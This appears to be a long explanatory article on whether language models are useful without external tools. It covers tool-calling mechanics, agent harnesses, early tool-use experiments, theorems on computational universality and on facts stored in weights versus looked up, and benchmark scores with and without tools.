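# Can language models be useful without external tools? Tool use, access to current state and what agents can do

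## What a model lacks on its own, and what the claim says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Since about 2022, developers have been connecting these models to other software, such as calculators, search engines, databases, email accounts and programs that run code. Each of these is a tool, and most products that people now call AI agents consist of a model plus tools. Many people who build agents think a model becomes useful only when it can call dependable programs and get current information, and that this access matters more than the quality of the model.

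That view combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others. To separate them, we first need to describe what a model is on its own.

### A model with nothing attached

A language model contains a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and a conversation does not change them. Text enters the model as tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a test of tool use, writes this as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. The process produces only tokens, so an email, a bank transfer and a recipe are all just strings of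 tokens at this stage.

Because a model's weights stay fixed, its knowledge ends at a cut-off date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the model's training data ends in June 2026 and gives a release date of 1 September 2026, so the data was already at least two months out of date at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cut-off of 30 April 2026. A later cut-off would not help with facts that never reach the training data, such as a company's client list.

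New facts can still get in through the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. It can now hold several novels. GPT-6 Astra takes 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for its current top model, Claude Fable 5.2. A model can use whatever someone puts there, including information missing from its weights. But the window's contents do not carry over from one request to the next. Anthropic's interface is stateless, according to the documentation of the software company Deno, so a program using it has to resend the whole conversation with each request.

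State is how things currently stand in the world or system a task concerns, such as the files in a code folder, an account balance or today's prices. A model without external tools can access only the state its input contains.

### One question about an exchange rate

An early example of something no model can know by itself comes from Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*: the exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham. Suppose someone asks how many dirhams a hundred dollars buys today. A model alone can produce a number, and if the rate has moved little since the training data ended, the number may even be close. The user has no way to tell. With a tool, the exchange goes like this:

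1. The program running the conversation sends the model the question together with a description of a tool: its name, what it does, and what inputs it takes (here, two currency codes).
2. The model produces a request in a fixed format instead of an answer. In Anthropic's version, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, the request has an identifier, the tool's name and the inputs, here USD and MAD.
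3. The program reads the request and queries a currency service over the network.
4. The service returns a rate. The program adds it to the conversation and sends everything back to the model: question, tool description, request and result.
5. The model continues from there. It may produce the answer, or another request, for instance to a calculator that multiplies the rate by a hundred. In that case steps 2 to 4 repeat.

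OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes essentially the same sequence, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, but even then a program separate from the model carries out the request. The rate is added only to the context window, so a new conversation starts without it.

The model can still make many mistakes, such as answering from memory without calling the tool, entering the wrong currency code, or misreading the result.

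A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call by writing a request. The surrounding software, called the harness, adds the tool's output to the model's input. The harness also holds the instructions, offers the tools, runs the approved requests and, according to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, determines whether to prompt the model again or stop. An agent is a model in a harness that calls tools repeatedly until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. Willison, in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, would not call a model that has only a calculator an agent, because it neither observes its surroundings nor changes them.

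### Computation, information, checking and action

Wang and colleagues sort tools into three groups: perception, action and computation. Treating checking as a separate fourth group helps in judging the practitioners' claim, because agents rely on it so heavily.

Computation means working out a result from inputs that are already there, as a calculator does. Information means reading state, as the currency service does. Checking means testing the model's output against an external standard, for example by running a program's tests or passing a proof to software that verifies each step. Action means changing state by sending the email, saving the file or issuing the refund. One tool can do several of these. Wang and colleagues point out that a single database command can calculate, read and write.

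The practitioners' claim usually concerns *deterministic* tools, which give the same output for the same input and state. When such a tool does a computation, anyone can repeat it, and any error in the answer must come from the request. Determinism matters even more for checking. If an agent runs a test, sees it fail, edits the code and sees the test pass, it can attribute the pass to the edit only if the old code would have failed again. When a test passes or fails at random, a pass is almost no evidence that the edit worked.

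Information from a tool needs to be true and current. A currency service that returned the same number every day would be broken. When a tool takes an action, it needs to do the right thing and do it only once, because calling an email tool twice with identical inputs sends two emails.

Determinism also doesn't guarantee that a tool's result is exact or relevant. The calculator in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) rounded every result to two decimal places. In one of the paper's examples, a text reports that 85 patients, or 23%, reached a hospital ward, and the model used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, is correct to two decimal places but irrelevant to the text.

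Many real tools are not deterministic in practice. Web search results and live pages change between calls. Other tools are themselves models. Of the five tools in Toolformer, the question-answering system was another language model and the translator was a neural network. Wang and colleagues' definition explicitly allows such tools. Salesforce's *Agent Harness* page contrasts a "probabilistic" agent with a "deterministic" harness that follows hard-coded rules. Its description of the harness is fair for permission checks but poor for web search.

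### The first tool-using models

The practitioners' claim doesn't seem to come from any single text, but all its parts were in print by early 2023. The early experiments had already produced mixed results.

Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs proposed a router that passes each question to a suitable module, such as a large language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. To test the idea on arithmetic, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. Although the model was trained only on single-digit sums, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error. Without a calculator, OpenAI's large 2020 model GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. When the researchers trained their model on numerals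 and tested it on numbers spelled out in words, accuracy fell to 16%. Since the calculator did all the sums, these errors all came from the language model's handling of the question.

Five months later Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the pattern that most agents still follow. The model alternates between writing out intermediate reasoning steps and taking actions, and each action returns an observation. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples and a simple way to search Wikipedia. Searching did not help on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, where the model scored 29.4% with reasoning alone, 25.7% with searches alone and 27.4% with both. On FEVER, which tests whether Wikipedia supports a statement, adding searches raised the score from 56.3% with reasoning alone to 60.9%.

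A hand-labelled sample of HotpotQA answers suggests why. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and none when it could search. With search, however, 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and the model made more reasoning errors. The model got its best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, by searching first and, if it ran out of steps, taking a majority vote among its own reasoned answers. The vote alone scored 33.4%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned why ReAct worked on planning tasks. It traced performance in a text-based household game mainly to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than to the mixing of reasoning with action.

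Toolformer, from Meta, changed the training instead of the prompt. GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and software ran them. A call was kept only if seeing it and its result reduced the model's error in predicting the next words by at least a set threshold. The baseline was the lower of the model's errors with no call and with a call but no result. Meta then trained the model further on the text with the remaining calls included.

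They also tested the finished model with its calls switched off, and GPT-3 with no tools, which makes Toolformer an unusually handy first look at whether tools beat a bigger model:

| Test | Main tool used | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on | GPT-3, about 25 times larger, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | calculator | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Dateset (questions that depend on today's date) | calendar | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
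| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Wikipedia search | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

The tool gain, which is the difference in score between tool calls on and off, was 25.6 percentage points on arithmetic, 21.4 on dates and 2.1 on general knowledge. On general knowledge, the larger model without tools scored 17 points higher than the smaller one with them. Schick and colleagues attribute this partly to a crude search engine and partly to their model being unable to refine a query after a bad result.

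The arithmetic row probably overstates how much the calculator helps, because the grading generally took the first number in the output as the answer, which left GPT-3 little room to work a problem out in writing. The date row is harder to explain away, because making a model larger doesn't give it access to the current date.

### Three claims in one

With that in hand, the practitioners' view comes apart into three claims of very different strength:

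- A model without tools is useless.
- Tools add more than a better model does.
- Some tasks are impossible without tools.

Taken literally, the claim that language models are useless without tools is false, because people often get value from text alone. Anthropic's own guide lists summarisation, translation and general-knowledge questions as work that needs no tool. Wang and colleagues add sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), because a tool for such a task would most likely be another language model, perhaps a weaker one. An unneeded tool can even do harm. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions that needed no tool. The models answered 98.2% of them when no tool was offered and 63.5% when a related but unnecessary tool was available, though the models differed a lot. People who call models useless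 without tools usually mean that such a model cannot do a whole job unattended, which is a claim about what "useful" means.

Testing the comparison claim, that tools add more than a better model does, requires running a weaker and a stronger model on the same tasks, each with and without tools. It counts against the claim if the stronger model without tools beats the weaker one with them, or if the gain from tools shrinks as models improve. Toolformer has one result on arithmetic that supports the claim and one on general knowledge that counts against it, so the claim cannot hold for tasks in general. A model also needs a certain level of ability before tools help it much, so the gain from tools cannot be fully separated from the quality of the model. When Schick and colleagues repeated their training on smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters scored much the same with tools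 as without, apart from some benefit from Wikipedia search.

Only a model doing the supposedly impossible task without tools would refute the impossibility claim. For information this looks hopeless, because today's rate is not in the weights and a lucky guess is not knowledge. For action the claim is close to true by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that being able to describe an action in text does not make a system able to perform it. Computation is much less settled. Karpas and colleagues predicted that language models would improve at arithmetic but never match the robustness of a 1970s pocket calculator. That prediction could fail, since a model can write out a long calculation step by step. Checking falls somewhere in between, because a model can reread its own work but may repeat the original mistake.

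### When a person does the tool's work

Even the secure part of the impossibility claim needs amending, because the model lacks access, and a tool is only one way to provide it. A person can look up the dirham rate and paste it into the question, check the model's code by running it and pasting back the error message, or act for the model by sending the email it drafted. *Tool Use 101*, a tutorial for developers, recommends something similar for simple cases. It advises skipping the tool when a single prompt that already contains the data is enough, because the tool-use loop adds delay and complexity.

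Wright (2026), in *Your Agent Is Not the Model*, compares the model to an architect who takes a brief and hands back paper plans, and the harness to the building crew that pours the concrete. The comparison is a good one, and it counts against the claim that a model is useless on its own, since people pay architects for their plans.

But a person passing information to and from a model is slow and has to know which facts to paste. Often the fact that matters is one nobody thought to look up. A model repairing a program may need to read dozens of files and run the tests after every change. Software can do this routinely, but most people would give up if they had to copy and paste everything by hand. So the same model without tools can be very useful for one hard question whose relevant facts fit on a page, and close to useless for a task that takes an afternoon of small steps. Much of the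 disagreement about whether models "need" tools probably comes from people picturing different tasks.

It also means that the whole system should be judged, not just the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends assessing a deployed system with its tools, memory and permissions included, and notes that restricting a system's access does not remove every way it could cause harm if its outputs influence people. For example, a person could send an email the model wrote, even if the model cannot send email itself.

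### Who argues what

Practitioners usually frame the argument around the harness, of which tools are the main part. The online guide *Agent Harness* summarises the view of Vivek Trivedy, of the agent-software company LangChain, that the model contains the intelligence and the harness makes it useful. This view comes closest to the claim that models are useless without tools. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, is more moderate. He calls the model one input into a running agent and complains that two years of argument about which model is smartest missed the other half of the system.

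The plainest statement of the comparison claim is in *The next AI phase is better agents not bigger models*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar by Jay Florence, a solution architect. Florence argues that the quality of the implementation matters far more than the size of the model, but offers no test with the model held fixed. Much of what Florence means by implementation, such as consistent documents and clear instructions, is not a tool. In *What if the harness mattered more than the model?*, Bhargava (2026) only asks whether a better harness could make a model that runs on one's own computer good enough.

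Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems almost daily, has credited both tools and models for recent progress. In September 2025 Willison called coding agents a "genuine step change" in how useful models are for programming, because they can run the code they write and correct the errors. Four months later Willison (2026) credited the models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, were only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet they seemed to have crossed a threshold that made many harder problems solvable. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, describes the same moment but credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and its harness, Claude Code. Wright carefully separates model from harness, but expects that smarter models may make some of today's harness features less useful.

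The investor Martin Casado says he alternates between three beliefs: that less harness is better because the capability comes from the models, that training a model and a harness together works best, and that harnesses have real value of their own. Miessler (2026) quotes him in *The Answer to the Harness Question* and replies that a harness carries both context about what the user wants and instructions for how to get it. Miessler would let the model work out how to get it, but someone still has to tell the model what the user wants.

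## What can be proved about models with and without tools

Of the three claims, the claim that some tasks are impossible without tools is the easiest to study mathematically. Several groups have published theorems about it since 2023. Some show that a language model can compute anything a computer can without using tools, while others show that tools make possible some tasks that text alone does not. These results can both be true because they rest on different assumptions about memory, how many tokens the model may use and what information it has.

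### Running any algorithm two symbols at a time

Computer scientists judge what a machine can compute by comparing it with a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which is standard in the field, no mechanical procedure can compute more than a Turing machine can. So a system that imitates a universal Turing machine exactly can run any algorithm, given enough time and memory.

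Schuurmans (2023) pointed out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, because its context window holds a bounded amount of text. Such a machine cannot run every program, so Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a separate memory that could grow. Simple pattern-matching code took each prompt from the memory, searched the model's output for values and saved them. With fifteen instruction prompts, one for each state of a very small universal Turing machine, the combination could run any program. The result does not establish whether a model needs an external memory to do this.

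Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove that the model's own output can serve as the memory. Their construction uses a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that dates from 1963. It keeps one string of symbols and repeats three steps:

1. Look at the first two symbols and find the rule for that pair.
2. Add the rule's output, which is one or two symbols, to the end of the string.
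3. Delete the first symbol.

If the string is A B C and the rule for A B gives D, the next string is B C D. Each step removes the first symbol and adds the rule's output to the end, so every symbol eventually reaches the front.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had already translated a universal Turing machine into 2,027 such rules. The 2026 version needs 1,857, over an alphabet of 249 symbols. All but 14 of the rules produce a single symbol. Each step also deletes one symbol, so these rules leave the string the same length. The other 14 are essential because they produce two symbols, which lengthens the string and gives the machine more memory.

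Lewandowski and colleagues then gave a version of Meta's Llama 4 a fixed instruction containing all the rules, followed by the two symbols to process. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens, to zero and fixed all random seeds. An automated search revised the instruction until the model gave the right output for all 1,857 pairs. Checking every pair completes the proof, because if the model handles every possible step correctly and always responds to the same input in the same way, a run of any length is also correct. They chose a model with public weights because nobody could repeat their earlier check after Google retired the Gemini model they had used.

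Even untrained networks with random weights passed the same test. Lewandowski and colleagues trained two small additional networks, one to translate the symbols into the untrained network's inputs and one to translate its outputs back. Every run succeeded above a certain network size. They conclude that training makes a model's ability to compute easier to direct, which they call programmability, but doesn't create that ability. The two trained translators may be doing some of the computation, but even if they aren't, the random networks' success means that passing the test is almost no evidence that a model is good.

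### Is the loop itself a tool?

In this proof, a program outside the model stores the growing string, presents two symbols at a time, removes the marker that ends each output and moves along by one place. This program is part of the harness and, by the definition used here, is not a tool, because the model never calls it. It does none of the calculation, since it would behave the same way for any algorithm. But it supplies unlimited memory, which a model with nothing attached does not have.

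How much depends on this part of the harness is the subject of a paper by Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*. They keep the model, its window and its numerical precision fixed, and vary only what the harness does with text that no longer fits in the window:

| What the harness does with text that doesn't fit | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | No more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
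| Slides the window along, adding one token per step | As much as a machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input |
| Slides the window along, adding one or two tokens per step | Anything computable |
| Reads from and writes to a separate memory | Anything computable |

The first row describes the commands in coding agents such as Claude Code that shorten a long conversation. A system that uses only this method cannot compare two strings of unlimited length or check the sum of two numbers of unlimited length. Cui and colleagues argue that how a system handles context affects what it can compute more than its model does. Practitioners hold a similar, informal belief about harnesses.

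The theorem gives practitioners less support than it seems to. The systems in all four rows behave alike until the text exceeds the context window, and windows now hold about a million tokens. The measure also ignores the quality of the model. Cui and colleagues themselves remark that if the harness can run Python programs, the whole system can compute anything, whatever the model, so even a system with a very poor model would get the top score.

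### Tools that add nothing, and one that adds everything

In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) examine which tools expand what a recurrent model can compute. Recurrent models read a text one token at a time and have a fixed amount of internal memory. Most current language models are instead transformers, which look back over the whole context window. A recurrent model with B bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ possible states.

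Zubić and colleagues first prove that a tool with finite memory and finite lists of commands and replies adds nothing to that range. They build a larger model whose state records the states of both the original model and the tool. Whenever the original model would call the tool, the larger model moves directly to the state that the call would have led to. If the tool has |M| possible states, this takes at most log₂|M| extra bits, rounded up, plus a small constant. A calculator whose memory can hold any of a hundred million values would need about 27 extra bits. This counts only working memory. The rules of arithmetic have to go into the model's fixed description, which they account for separately.

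A small fixed model can run any algorithm if it has an unlimited tape and commands to read a cell, write to it and move one place. For example, one such model can test whether two strings of n bits are identical for every n, while a recurrent model without a tool needs at least 2ⁿ states. With fewer states, two different first strings would leave the recurrent model in the same state, so it would give the same answer for both, even when the second string matches only one of them.

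Representing 2ⁿ states takes only n bits of memory, just enough to remember the first string. A model with a gigabyte of working memory would reach its limit with a string of about eight billion bits.

Zubić and colleagues' models need a tape because they cannot reread what they have written. The model in Lewandowski and colleagues' proof works mostly by rereading its own output, so it doesn't need one. In both cases the extra power comes from memory that can grow and that the model can reread, which a transcript can provide as well as a tool can. The impossibility claim therefore fails in principle for computation.

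The first result also requires the tool's replies to follow from a fixed starting state, the input text and the commands, a condition that matters more for the practitioners' claim. A calculator meets it, but a currency service doesn't, because its replies depend on a market and no model can reproduce them just by being larger. Zubić and colleagues add that without such conditions even a one-bit tool could hold the answer to a question that no algorithm can settle.

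### What it costs to do without a tool

A model may need an impractical number of steps to do what it can do in principle. In Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini's construction, moving the tape position one place to the left takes n − 1 steps on a string of n symbols, but moving it one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. With 1,000 symbols, a single move to the right needs almost a billion calls to the model. If the model made one random error per million calls, the chance of completing that move without an error would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The construction was meant to make a proof possible, and a model that writes out a calculation as a person would needs far fewer steps. Still, knowing that a model can run any algorithm in principle is little help to a user who wants to know what it can do in practice.

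In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) present two theorems that compare a model able to run Python code with the same model restricted to text. The first is about the set of all outputs that a model produces with probability at least ε, a chosen threshold. They state that for some ε and some family of problems, the set for the model with the tool contains every output in the text model's set, and others.

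To find an output that only the model with the tool can reach, they use a random oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same answer if the question comes up again. Suppose that a correct solution y has to include the oracle's answer. A model with access to the oracle can ask. A text model can only guess, and a guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so

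q(y) = p(y) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where p(y) is the probability of producing y with the tool and q(y) the probability without it. With 20 bits, the text model is already about a million times less likely to produce the solution. Any ε between the two probabilities then separates the models.

The second theorem is that, for any limit on tokens, some problem is large enough that a program to solve it fits within the limit but the same steps written out in text don't. For example, a program that loops over ten million numbers and checks each one takes a few dozen tokens, and it takes no more for a hundred million. A model that does the checks in text has to write something for each one. Even at one token per check, ten million checks would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window more than nine times.

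Tools do not always save tokens in practice. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model often used fewer tokens in total when it could run code, while a 4-billion-parameter model used up to about 35% more. *MathConstraint* (2026), which tests models on combinatorial puzzles, found that tool calls and reasoning text can partly replace each other.

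Lin and Xu tested their argument on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and let it run Python. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The test problems came from AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 hard olympiad-level problems.

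| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the AIME differences after 256 attempts are only two problems in one year and three in the other. On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve.

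The comparison may not isolate the effect of the tool, though. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model in the same way, but in these results they describe only the tool model as trained and label the text model "Qwen3 8B". If that is the original model without the extra training, the training explains part of the gap, especially at one attempt. This explanation is less likely at 256 attempts, because earlier work cited by Lin and Xu found that such training in text tends to lower scores when a model gets many attempts. Both models also had to stop after 16,384 tokens, far fewer than current models can use.

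Python helped even on the problems that seemed least suited to computation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each problem lent itself to computation, and Python added about nine points at 256 attempts on the problems with the lowest ratings. In the transcripts, the model being tested sometimes used code to check a conjecture on a few cases before looking for a proof.

### What the two theorems assume

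The first theorem depends on the random oracle, which is a poor example of computation. Nobody can calculate the oracle's answers, however much time they have, because the answers are random and exist only inside it. The text model fails because it lacks this information, so only the second theorem is about computation. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 bits that looks random. But the algorithm for SHA-256 is public, so a model could in principle follow it in text, at great length, and get the right answer with a probability far above 2⁻²⁵⁶.

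Lin and Xu's argument does not establish the inclusion half of the theorem. They argue that a model with a tool can produce any text solution by never calling the tool. That shows the solution's probability is above zero, but the theorem needs it to stay above ε. Offering a tool changes the model's input, which can change the probability of every output. Suppose a model reaches a good text solution 30% of the time, but when Python is available, it writes code instead in half of those cases and fails. The text solution now appears 15% of the time, so if ε is 20%, it is no longer in the set.

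This happened when Paturi and colleagues offered models tools they didn't need. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a case in which access to Python led an older 7-billion-parameter model to take an inefficient and wrong approach to a competition problem. The inclusion holds for a developer who can leave the tool out whenever text works better, but only measurement can show whether it holds for a particular model with the tool switched on.

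The second theorem has a different problem. Lin and Xu compare strategies, so a text model that solves the same problem by a shorter route counts as using a different strategy. For example, a loop that adds up all the whole numbers to ten million takes ten million additions. A text model can't carry out that loop, but it can get the answer, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The theorem matters for the many problems that have no known shortcut.

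A short program can also depend on a large input. One of Lin and Xu's examples solves a system of 1,000 equations with a single command. That command is enough only if the equations are already stored where the program can read them. If the model has to type in the million coefficients, the amount it writes grows with the size of the problem. Much of the reduction in what the model has to write therefore comes from giving the program access to state.

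Finally, the program has to be right. Suppose a model gets each written step of a calculation right with probability 0.9999, and writes a correct program for the whole calculation with probability 0.9. For ten steps, writing out the steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the program. For 10,000 steps, writing them out succeeds only about 37% of the time, while the program still succeeds 90% of the time. The two methods break even at roughly 1,050 steps. These numbers are invented, but in general, success with a tool depends much less on the length of the calculation and much more on whether the model has understood the problem. A better model improves both probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show that the tool matters more than the model.

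There is less theory about checking. *T1* (2025), a paper on small models that check answers with tools, considers a model that has to judge whether an equation a + b = c is true. Under the paper's bound, a model without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows with M³, where M sets the size of the problem, while a model with a tool that does the addition need not memorise any. But the argument assumes that the model memorises addition as a table. A model that has learned to add column by column needs no table, so the bound is best read as describing small models that memorise.

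### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

The proofs about information are simpler and favour tools much more clearly. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that stores facts in its weights with one that looks them up. Each fact has three parts, such as a person's name, the attribute "birthplace" and the value "Germany".

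Their limit on storage comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can exist in at most 2ᵇᴾ different versions. Each possible database needs a version of its own, since two different databases require different answers to at least one question. If there are n people, and attribute a can take vₐ different values, this gives

P ≥ (n / b) × Σ log₂ vₐ,

where the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

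For their experiments, Houliston and colleagues invented people with four attributes, which could take 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 values. Describing each person therefore takes about 31.2 bits. Models seem to store only about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of each parameter's numerical precision, so each person needs at least 15.6 parameters, or about 3.9 per fact. The very small models the researchers trained needed about 8 per fact, roughly twice the minimum.

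At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most about 2 gigabytes of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) mentions estimates of up to 3.6 bits, which would raise the limit to 3.6 gigabytes. According to the paper, better training methods can free some space by reducing the share of parameters used for grammar or reasoning, but they don't remove the limit because unrelated facts still take up as many bits as before.

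Looking facts up has no such limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about a database of any size. The model only has to recognise which attribute the question asks about, copy the name into a query and copy the result into the answer. The number of parameters it needs depends on how many attributes there are, but not on how many people are in the database. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

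In the experiments, models did learn something like it, but only when trained on enough data. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models with a lookup tool still mostly memorised the answers and did badly on databases they had not seen. With more facts, they learned the general method, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing. The researchers also trained existing models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 50,000 new facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a text, and the scores of smaller models fell most. Learning to use the lookup tool took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged.

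The conference version of the paper is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. That claim is fair for a long list of unrelated facts, but real facts are often related. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to store the facts. The lookup result also assumes that a correct database exists and that the question names the right entry.

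A larger model helps with facts that were in its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that, across 38 models, accuracy depends on model size and on how often the topic appears in the training data. Larger models mainly gained on obscure topics, since smaller ones already did well on common ones. So for these facts, a larger model and a search tool are partial substitutes, as they were in Toolformer's general-knowledge test.

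### When the model can only guess

Making a language model larger doesn't help it state a fact that is in neither its weights nor its context. Suppose a bank has just sent a customer a random six-digit code, with all one million codes equally likely. The model's answer depends on its weights, its context and perhaps chance, all of which are independent of the code. Any answer it gives therefore has a one in a million probability of being correct, whatever the model's size. If it sometimes declines to answer, its overall probability of answering correctly is even lower.

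Most facts are easier to guess than a random code. Today's exchange rate, for example, is probably close to last month's. In general, a model cannot be right more often than the probability of the most likely value, given everything in its weights and context. A better model can get closer to this limit by making better use of old data and small clues.

In an appendix, Lin and Xu extend their guessing argument to search engines, databases and other sources of outside information. The argument fits these cases much better than it fits Python. They also note that such a tool doesn't have to be deterministic. Search results may change from hour to hour and still contain a fact that the model could not have guessed.

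Software shows how quickly remembered facts can go out of date. Programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. From time to time a new version of a library changes in a way that stops older code from working. Suppose this happens to a library once a year on average, at random times, and that a model's training data ended nine months ago. The probability that no such change has happened since is

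e^(−1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.47.

So what the model remembers about using that library is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a program uses ten such libraries, and they change independently, the probability that the model's memory is still valid for all of them is

e^(−10 × 0.75) ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 1,800. More recent training data helps, but not enough. With the two-month gap that Claude Fable 5.1 had when it was released, the figure for ten libraries would be about 0.19.

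The example is deliberately harsh, because most changes to a library affect only some of its functions, and a program may not use those. If only one change in five matters to the program, the probability after nine months rises to about 0.86 for one library and 0.22 for ten. Many projects also keep using old versions on purpose, in which case the model's memory may be exactly right. But the model still needs information about which versions the project uses, which is also part of the current state.

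A model without tools can get around some of this by writing a program that looks up the exchange rate or checks the installed version when somebody runs it. The person running the program gets the value but the model doesn't, so this doesn't help when what the model writes next depends on that value.

The limit also disappears if someone pastes the missing information into the prompt. Given the version numbers and current documentation of all ten libraries, a model without tools can work from that text instead of guessing, and its performance depends on how well it interprets the text.

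## The same model tested with tools and without them

A model can only guess at a fact it has never received, so tools must help with some questions. Researchers have to find out by experiment how common those questions are and how much tools help with the rest. They usually run one model on the same questions with tools on and off, as Schick and colleagues did with Toolformer. The gain from tools is the share of questions the model answered correctly only with tools, minus the share it answered correctly only without them.

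The design's weakness is that its result depends on the choice of questions. Tools would raise almost any model's score by nearly 100 points on a test of today's exchange rates, but by almost nothing on a test of two-digit sums. A designer could produce any figure in between by mixing the two, so an average gain means little unless the reader knows what the questions were.

Whether a task needs a tool depends partly on which model attempts it, so even careful designers find it hard to say which tasks need one. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 tasks about photographs, screenshots and diagrams, each meant to require at least two kinds of tool. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools on the candidate tasks and removed the ones it solved. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, still solved 38 of the 209 without tools.

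### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is less suited to tools. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes it as a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities, designed so that nobody could answer them with a quick internet search.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and code execution, a gain of 7.9 points. DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, are 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, a gain of 17.3 points. DeepSeek's model started lower and gained more than twice as many points, partly because it had more wrong answers to correct. But its net gain was also larger as a share of the questions it missed without tools, at 30% compared with 18% for Anthropic's model.

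These four scores also allow a rough test of the claim that tools add more than a better model does. The DeepSeek model with tools beat Mythos Preview without them, 60.0% to 56.8%, which supports the claim. That 3-point difference is weak evidence by itself, because two companies ran the tests in different harnesses and DeepSeek gives no details of its tools. Mythos Preview led by 14.1 points when neither model had tools and by 4.7 points when both did, so tools narrowed the gap but did not close it.

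In the Mythos Preview run with tools, the harness also shortened the conversation every 50,000 tokens and let the model continue for up to 3 million tokens in total. Some of the 7.9 points may come from this extra room to work rather than from the tools. Anthropic made a cleaner comparison for Claude Fable 5.1 by capping both runs at a million tokens and not shortening the conversation in either.

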